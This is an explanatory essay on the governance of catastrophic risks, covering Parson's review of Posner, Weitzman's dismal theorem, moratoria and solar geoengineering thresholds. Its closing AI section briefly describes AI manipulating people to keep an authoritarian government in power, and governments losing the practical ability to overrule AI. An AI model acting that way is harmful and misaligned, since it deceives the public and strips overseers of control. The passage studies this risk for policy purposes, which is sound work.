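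This is a good reply, and Parson concedes part of it. He says that the exercise provides the "salutary discipline" of making people ask what the research is worth, and that extreme enough hypothetical cases would settle the choice either way. Nobody would run a collider with a one in ten chance of destroying the Earth. So probabilities can override disagreements about the value of knowledge. They failed to do so at Brookhaven largely because the bounds on the probability were so far apart, and Parson's argument gives too little weight to this uncertainty. His claim that calculation cannot settle such choices by itself is more convincing than his suggestion that it doesn't help at all.

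### Tails and the dismal theorem

Parson thinks cost-benefit analysis can be used even for risks with a catastrophic tail. Analysts routinely apply the method to risks, and they can give extra weight to extreme outcomes if people are especially averse to them. He would use it for asteroids and climate change, where the aim is mostly to buy safety at a reasonable cost.

He suspects that mid-sized disasters account for most of the expected loss, but that depends on how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. If a disaster ten times as bad is a hundred times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss, and an analyst can safely ignore the most extreme disasters. But if it is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much. At the same rate, a disaster a hundred times as bad adds four times as much, and the total keeps growing for as long as worse disasters are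 possible.

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change may have a tail of this dangerous sort. He calls Parson's review "insightful" in a footnote, but his result threatens cost-benefit analysis in one of the two cases where Parson was comfortable with it. Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. After allowing for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from thawing soils, he estimated a chance of roughly 5% that warming would exceed 10°C and 1% that it would exceed 20°C. He calls these figures wildly uncertain, and his main point is that the uncertainty makes matters worse.

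His "dismal theorem" explains why. Economists often assume that future consumption follows a bell curve whose width they know. In reality they have to estimate the width from limited data, and it might be much greater than they think. Allowing for this fattens the tail. If y is the logarithm of future consumption, the probability of a very bad outcome now falls only as a power of y:

probability ∝ |y|⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾

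Here n is the number of observations and k reflects prior knowledge. An extra dollar matters more the poorer people become. Its value is proportional to e^(−ηy), where η measures aversion to risk, so it grows exponentially as consumption collapses. This exponential term eventually dominates for any finite number of observations, so the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is infinite.

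To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, which he derives from a money value for civilization modeled on the value of a statistical life. This value, λ, is measured as a multiple of consumption per person. The results then depend on λ, and nobody knows its right value. In his example, η is 2, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove that risk. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000.

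Weitzman calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", and his formula can supply a rate for trading benefits against risk, which Posner's modest version lacks. With λ at 1,000, doubling everyone's consumption would justify at most a one in 2,000 chance of ending civilization, and even unlimited wealth would justify only about one in 1,000. With λ at 100, both limits are ten times higher. These limits make the principle more specific, but their reliability depends on the value of λ, which is a guess.

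He wants economists to study extreme outcomes instead of cutting them off, and to admit how much their answers depend on where they set the cutoff. He does not conclude that society should abandon cost-benefit analysis or spend without limit on climate change. Asteroids worry him less than climate change because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past impacts. He also lists strangelets and "runaway computer systems" among the possible nightmares, but considers climate change more serious, partly on intuition.

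Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews economists' criticisms of the theorem. Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, pointed out that an infinite value for the first dollar sent to the future does not mean society should send everything. Once people in the future are sure of having something, the next dollar is worth much less, and the best amount to send is finite. Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee the future a minimum income. If policy can only make disasters less likely, the infinity may remain. With the damage function in one standard climate model and a plausible tail for temperature, it remains whenever η is above 1.5, and Weitzman's example uses 2. Millner is also unconvinced by criticisms of the fat tail itself.

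He does accept the objection to Weitzman's assumption about human welfare. The theorem requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Other reasonable formulas without this property can give finite answers that barely depend on the tail. This solves the mathematical problem but leaves the ethical question of how bad society should consider a catastrophe. Asking individuals may not settle that question. Millner shows that even if no one regards catastrophe as infinitely bad, a standard way of combining people's preferences can make it infinitely bad for society, because the most risk-averse people dominate the total. This result supports Parson's doubts about adding up individual values better than his own hint about Posner does, and it extends them to climate change, where he did not apply them.

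### Several catastrophes at once

Posner applies his rule to each risk separately, as most cost-benefit studies do. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this approach can lead to serious errors when prevention is expensive. Their model expresses the cost of averting each disaster as a permanent tax on consumption, and the benefit as the largest share of consumption people would give up to avoid it. It may be best not to avert some disasters even if averting each one on its own would be worth the cost.

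In an example worked out from their model with η equal to 2, averting disaster A costs 50% of consumption, and people would pay up to 65%. Disasters B and C each cost 15% to avert, and people would pay up to 40% for each.

| Disasters averted | Equivalent rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| A only | 43% |
| B only, or C only | 42% |
| A, B and C | 51% |
| B and C | 69% |

If society could avert only one disaster, it should choose A. Averting all three would be better, but the best policy is to avert B and C and live with the risk of A. Paying for A takes half of the consumption that is left, and that sacrifice is greater once B and C no longer threaten the future.

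The possibility of other disasters can also strengthen the case for averting one. When η is above 1, people will pay more to avert it because the others make the future poorer, which makes each further loss more painful. The American Economic Association concludes that governments should consider all sources of catastrophic risk together.

How much this matters for Posner's four risks depends on what prevention costs. Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary rule for a few projects that are small compared with the economy, and asteroid telescopes are that small. Climate policy is larger, but Parson cites estimates that keeping carbon dioxide below twice its preindustrial level would cost between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of future output. That is far less than the 50% in the example, so valuing climate policy separately would probably cause a much smaller error.

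## Institutions for extreme threats, from bioterrorism to AI

Governments can buy most of their protection against asteroids, but spending helps much less against bioterrorism. The knowledge needed to modify a virus is cheap to acquire, widespread and closely tied to useful medicine, and Parson thinks that controlling it is close to impossible. The remaining option is to control people by deciding who may work in sensitive fields, how much scrutiny those researchers must accept and what they may publish, and by giving the police more power over everyone else.

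Parson partly agrees with Posner that some limits of this kind may be warranted. He thinks scientists too readily assume that a free society requires complete freedom of research, a claim that serves their own interests and could well be false. He also accepts that civil libertarians may not have grasped how serious the danger is. They have their own reason to worry about a catastrophic attack, since it would surely lead to much harsher restrictions than any proposed at the time.

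But Parson finds Posner's argument one-sided, because security advocates have not shown that they respect civil liberties or can be trusted to keep restrictions to a minimum. Posner also ignores the liberties people have already given up when he adds up what society sacrifices to reduce the risk.

Weighing liberty against security requires knowing how well particular measures work, and some of that evidence has to stay secret. If a government wants to stop scientists from publishing work on how a virus spreads, the value of the ban depends on what terrorists could do without the research. Officials would least want to discuss that in public, so critics have to take their word for it. Parson concludes that bioterrorism needs an assessment process that is "both trusted and secret", but he doubts that anyone knows how to design one, or even whether it can be done. Showing the evidence to outside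 reviewers would help, but the public would still have to trust the reviewers.

### Posner's proposed institutions

Posner proposes a science court for disputes that depend on technical evidence, and a board to review dangerous research before it goes ahead. He also wants powerful international organizations to enforce environmental agreements and coordinate investigations of possible bioterrorists. Parson endorses the international organizations, regulation of greenhouse gas emissions, and more public spending on catastrophic risks. He is generally sympathetic to limits on research, but his review does not discuss the science court or the review board.

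An obvious objection to both is that they let experts decide too much. Physicists can judge better than a jury whether a strangelet would be stable, but their training does not qualify them to decide how much danger other people should accept for the sake of knowledge. They may also want the experiment to go ahead.

Experts can neglect extreme risks too. Climate science has a huge system of official assessments, but Parson complains that they concentrate on well-supported average estimates and give little serious attention even to the top quarter of the standard range of projected warming. They do this despite decades of advice that less likely but more damaging outcomes matter more for decisions. He thinks this is partly because discussing such outcomes can hurt experts professionally.

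Posner repeats the opposite accusation, that climate scientists exaggerate the danger to attract research money. Parson calls this nonsense because cutting emissions would require more research on energy technology, which would probably leave less of a limited budget for climate science. An opportunistic scientist would instead say that the risks are too uncertain to act on and ask for more research. This answers the charge about money well, though scientists could have other reasons to exaggerate.

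Parson also cites a 1995 study by Granger Morgan and David Keith that collected anonymous judgments from a dozen eminent climate scientists. Anonymity protects scientists from the professional consequences of talking about extremes, but makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad estimate. Secret assessments of bioterrorism have a more serious version of this problem.

### The dilemma of knowledge and control

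In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) asked again what institutions could manage such risks. These institutions need enough knowledge to choose a response and enough control to carry it out. The historian of science David Collingridge argued in 1980 that society rarely has both at the same time. When a technology is new, its harms are too unclear for anyone to know what to regulate. By the time the harms are clear, the people and businesses that depend on the technology resist regulation.

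Parson thinks this dilemma is real but often manageable. New technologies can cause harm in familiar ways, and regulators who understand how a pollutant spreads do not need to understand every new machine that emits it. Regulators often act late, as they did with car exhaust, but tend to catch up.

Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyze, because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes. But competent organizations run a limited number of facilities or standardized machines, and almost everyone supports strict safety rules. Engineers can therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly how an accident would happen. Parson cites estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster will eventually cause about 4,000 deaths, while pollution from American coal plants caused 13,200 in 2010 alone. He imagines replacing those plants with Soviet-style reactors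 and having three Chernobyls a year, and says this would still save thousands of lives. (His figures give about 1,100, but the comparison is still striking.)

Parson treats research that might threaten civilization separately. His examples are the collider, the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, and more recent attempts to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals. Knowledge of these risks is extremely poor, but control over the research is unusually strong because public agencies fund much of it and the scientists involved form small, close networks. He tentatively counts these cases as successes, but admits that the risk assessments may have been largely ceremonial and that humanity may just have been lucky.

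Bioterrorism lacks this advantage. Parson notes that gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200, and that enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home. The only broad options he sees are to intervene earlier, while researchers are still developing such capabilities, or to give up and hope for the best.

To intervene earlier, governments would have to act on weaker evidence. Parson suggests that risk assessments should explore speculative dangers, including how people might want to use a new capability, while being explicit about uncertainty. If this made speculation respectable, it would reduce the professional penalties for it, which he thinks distort climate assessments. He thinks governments should be willing to restrict some technologies, and even some research, before they know exactly which controls they need. They could then tighten or loosen the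 rules as they learn more. He would give bodies with technical expertise more authority to do this, including some power to decide what the rules cover.

Parson acknowledges that this would shift power from democratic institutions to technocratic ones and make regulators harder to hold accountable. The objection to Posner's science court therefore also applies to Parson's proposal. In 2007 he was "deeply skeptical about who to trust" with decisions about liberty and security, and the later article does not identify anyone to trust with them. It also assumes that governments will loosen controls when a danger turns out to be small, which they may find hard to do.

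### When moratoria help or harm

In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) examined twelve cases in which governments or scientists suspended an activity. A moratorium has to specify what it suspends, whom it binds and when it ends, and they found that the right choices depend mainly on its purpose.

One purpose of a pause is to gain time to study a danger and develop controls. This worked well for the DNA experiments of the 1970s. Scientists paused the riskiest ones, matched laboratory precautions to the expected danger, and resumed under cautious guidelines that they later relaxed without mishap. The pause in influenza research went worse. Researchers seemed to regard public fear as the main problem, and reports of safety lapses at laboratories then increased that fear. The US government responded by suspending funding for a broader range of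 experiments. Neither set of new safety rules dealt with people who might create a dangerous virus on purpose, the threat Posner worries about.

Countries can also use a moratorium to make negotiation easier. In the 1940s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left existing claims alone but provided that nothing a country did there afterward could strengthen its claim, so countries no longer had a reason to build bases just to assert their claims against rivals. The arrangement has lasted for decades, although the countries never settled who owns what.

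A moratorium is much less useful when opponents consider the activity wrong in itself, because more research cannot resolve their objection or end the moratorium. Scientists advising the International Whaling Commission have repeatedly reported that some species can be hunted without risk of extinction. These findings have not persuaded opponents of whaling, and Herzog and Parson think they may have made the conflict worse.

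### Thresholds for climate engineering

Herzog and Parson asked whether a moratorium would help with climate engineering, especially spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying could cool the Earth within about a year and would cost hundreds or thousands of times less than the same cooling from emission cuts. But it could damage the ozone layer and would do nothing about ocean acidification. If spraying offset several degrees of warming and then stopped, the warming would return within months. A dozen or so countries could probably do it alone.

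A moratorium meant to manage these risks has to stop dangerous interventions while allowing the experiments needed to understand them. This is difficult because the two differ only in size. Parson and Keith proposed a solution in 2013, using two thresholds for how much an experiment changes the Earth's energy balance. Their critic Hamilton (2013), in *Geoengineering: Governance Before Research Please*, gives the figures:

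| Change in energy balance | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.000001 watts per square meter | Research may proceed under existing rules, with self-regulation and a public registry |
| Between the two thresholds | Left open |
| Above 0.01 watts per square meter | Moratorium |

If these figures are averages over the whole Earth, an experiment at the lower threshold would reflect about 500 megawatts of sunlight, roughly the output of one medium-sized power station. The upper threshold is 10,000 times higher, but still almost 400 times smaller than the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. An intervention of that size, kept up for decades, would cool the Earth by only about a hundredth of a degree. The thresholds therefore leave a wide margin against direct effects on the climate.

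Hamilton, a professor of public ethics, objects that the thresholds measure the wrong thing. He worries that research will create a group of scientists, companies and politicians with an interest in continuing it, and that the prospect of a cheap fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions. A handful of projects could together have these effects even if each was far below the lower threshold. He also points out that Keith wanted to run such experiments himself. Hamilton wants governments to set up comprehensive oversight before the research begins.

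This objection is especially serious for Parson because it is Collingridge's dilemma applied to his proposal. Herzog and Parson replied that governments would make the important decisions, and that companies would have little chance to profit from influencing them because the technology is cheap and conventional. They thought there would probably never be a private market for global climate control.

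That prediction now looks doubtful. Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase* reports that Stardust, a US-Israeli company, raised $60 million to test proprietary reflective particles, and CFG's *From moratorium to mandate* says the company plans to sell its technology to governments. Herzog and Parson did allow for something like this. They thought the most plausible danger was that contractors would gain too much influence over the agencies that pay them. They suggested limiting private funding and proprietary technology, and requiring an explicit decision at set points to continue a research program. These measures answer Hamilton better than the thresholds do.

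### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Parson has continued to support geoengineering research while looking for ways to restrain deployment. He advised the secretariat of the international Climate Overshoot Commission. Its report proposed a moratorium alongside careful efforts to build knowledge, according to Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023). Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) opposed a stricter "non-use agreement", under which governments would also ban outdoor experiments and refuse to fund research. They argued that such an agreement would deprive future policymakers of knowledge they might need.

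Parson is also more confident about the technology than some scientists who favor studying it. In an April 2025 post, *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger*, he wrote that its harmful side effects were "well understood and small" compared with the climate damage it would avoid. The climate scientist Robock (2025) replied that he agreed with the rest of the post but that researchers are still trying to measure the risks. Robock's position fits better with Parson's own case for research, which depends on there being a lot left to learn.

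However, research would not settle who may use the technology. The University of Chicago makes this point in describing a workshop on how a moratorium might work, which Parson organized with Keith and two others. Legal Planet's *Legislating Sunlight Reflection in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) reports that Parson took the subject to the Parliament of Latin America and the Caribbean in June 2026.

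Some supporters of research think a moratorium would be a mistake. In *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* (Just Security, May 2025), Biniaz and Bodansky agree that deployment would be premature, but they expect a negotiated moratorium to restrain mainly the countries that would have behaved responsibly anyway. They also think it would be hard to lift, and note that the pause in commercial whaling agreed in 1982 has become a ban in practice. They would prefer that governments, funders and researchers each declare deployment premature.

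Their warning about whaling is persuasive, since climate engineering also has opponents whom no amount of research is likely to satisfy. But like a moratorium, the declaration they propose instead would not stop a determined government, as they admit. It would also do less to reassure countries about what their rivals are doing. McLaren and Corry (2025) draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that putting science first has failed and that a deal against deployment might make responsible research possible.

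Governments have begun to take positions on solar geoengineering. Geoengineering News (2026), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates*, reports that in April 2026 the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) describes bills in many US state legislatures to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment. SRM360's *How Should SRM Be Governed?* attributes proposed state bans partly to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory.

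Herzog and Parson expected opposition on principle to matter less as climate damage grew. There is little sign of this so far, and the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026) lists more than 600 academics as supporters. But SRM360 finds that policymakers are more receptive to moratoria that exempt small experiments, which is the basic idea behind Parson and Keith's thresholds.

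### Artificial intelligence

Parson's 2016 article lists AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because nobody can define their exact boundaries. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) apply the dilemma of knowledge and control to AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*. They expect AI to be harder to govern than most other contested technologies, because it could transform many other fields of research and because even experts often cannot explain how a system reaches its results.

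They also point out that private companies do much of the leading research, and that some are rich enough to pay for speculative work far from any product. Governments therefore lack much of the control that public funding gave them over the collider and the early DNA experiments. Like bioterrorism, AI could be both poorly understood and weakly controlled.

Parson and colleagues divide most existing work on AI's effects into two groups. The larger group addresses immediate problems, such as biased algorithms, privacy and liability for accidents, and the other addresses existential risks from extremely advanced AI. They consider both important, but study the neglected range between them because others are already doing excellent work at either end.

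In this middle range, AI acts on a much larger scale than any person or organization does now, but people still largely control it. It might coordinate economic activity across many companies, make some decisions that legislatures or courts make now, or manipulate people well enough to keep an authoritarian government in power. Parson and colleagues admit that it may be unclear how much control people really have, which blurs the boundary with existential risk. For example, a government that handed many of its decisions to AI could keep formal authority over them long after losing the practical ability to overrule them.

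Posner set superintelligent machines aside as decades away. More than two decades have since passed, so even if his forecast was roughly right, it is no longer a reason to leave them out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (November 2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes giving governments the power to block risky training and requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
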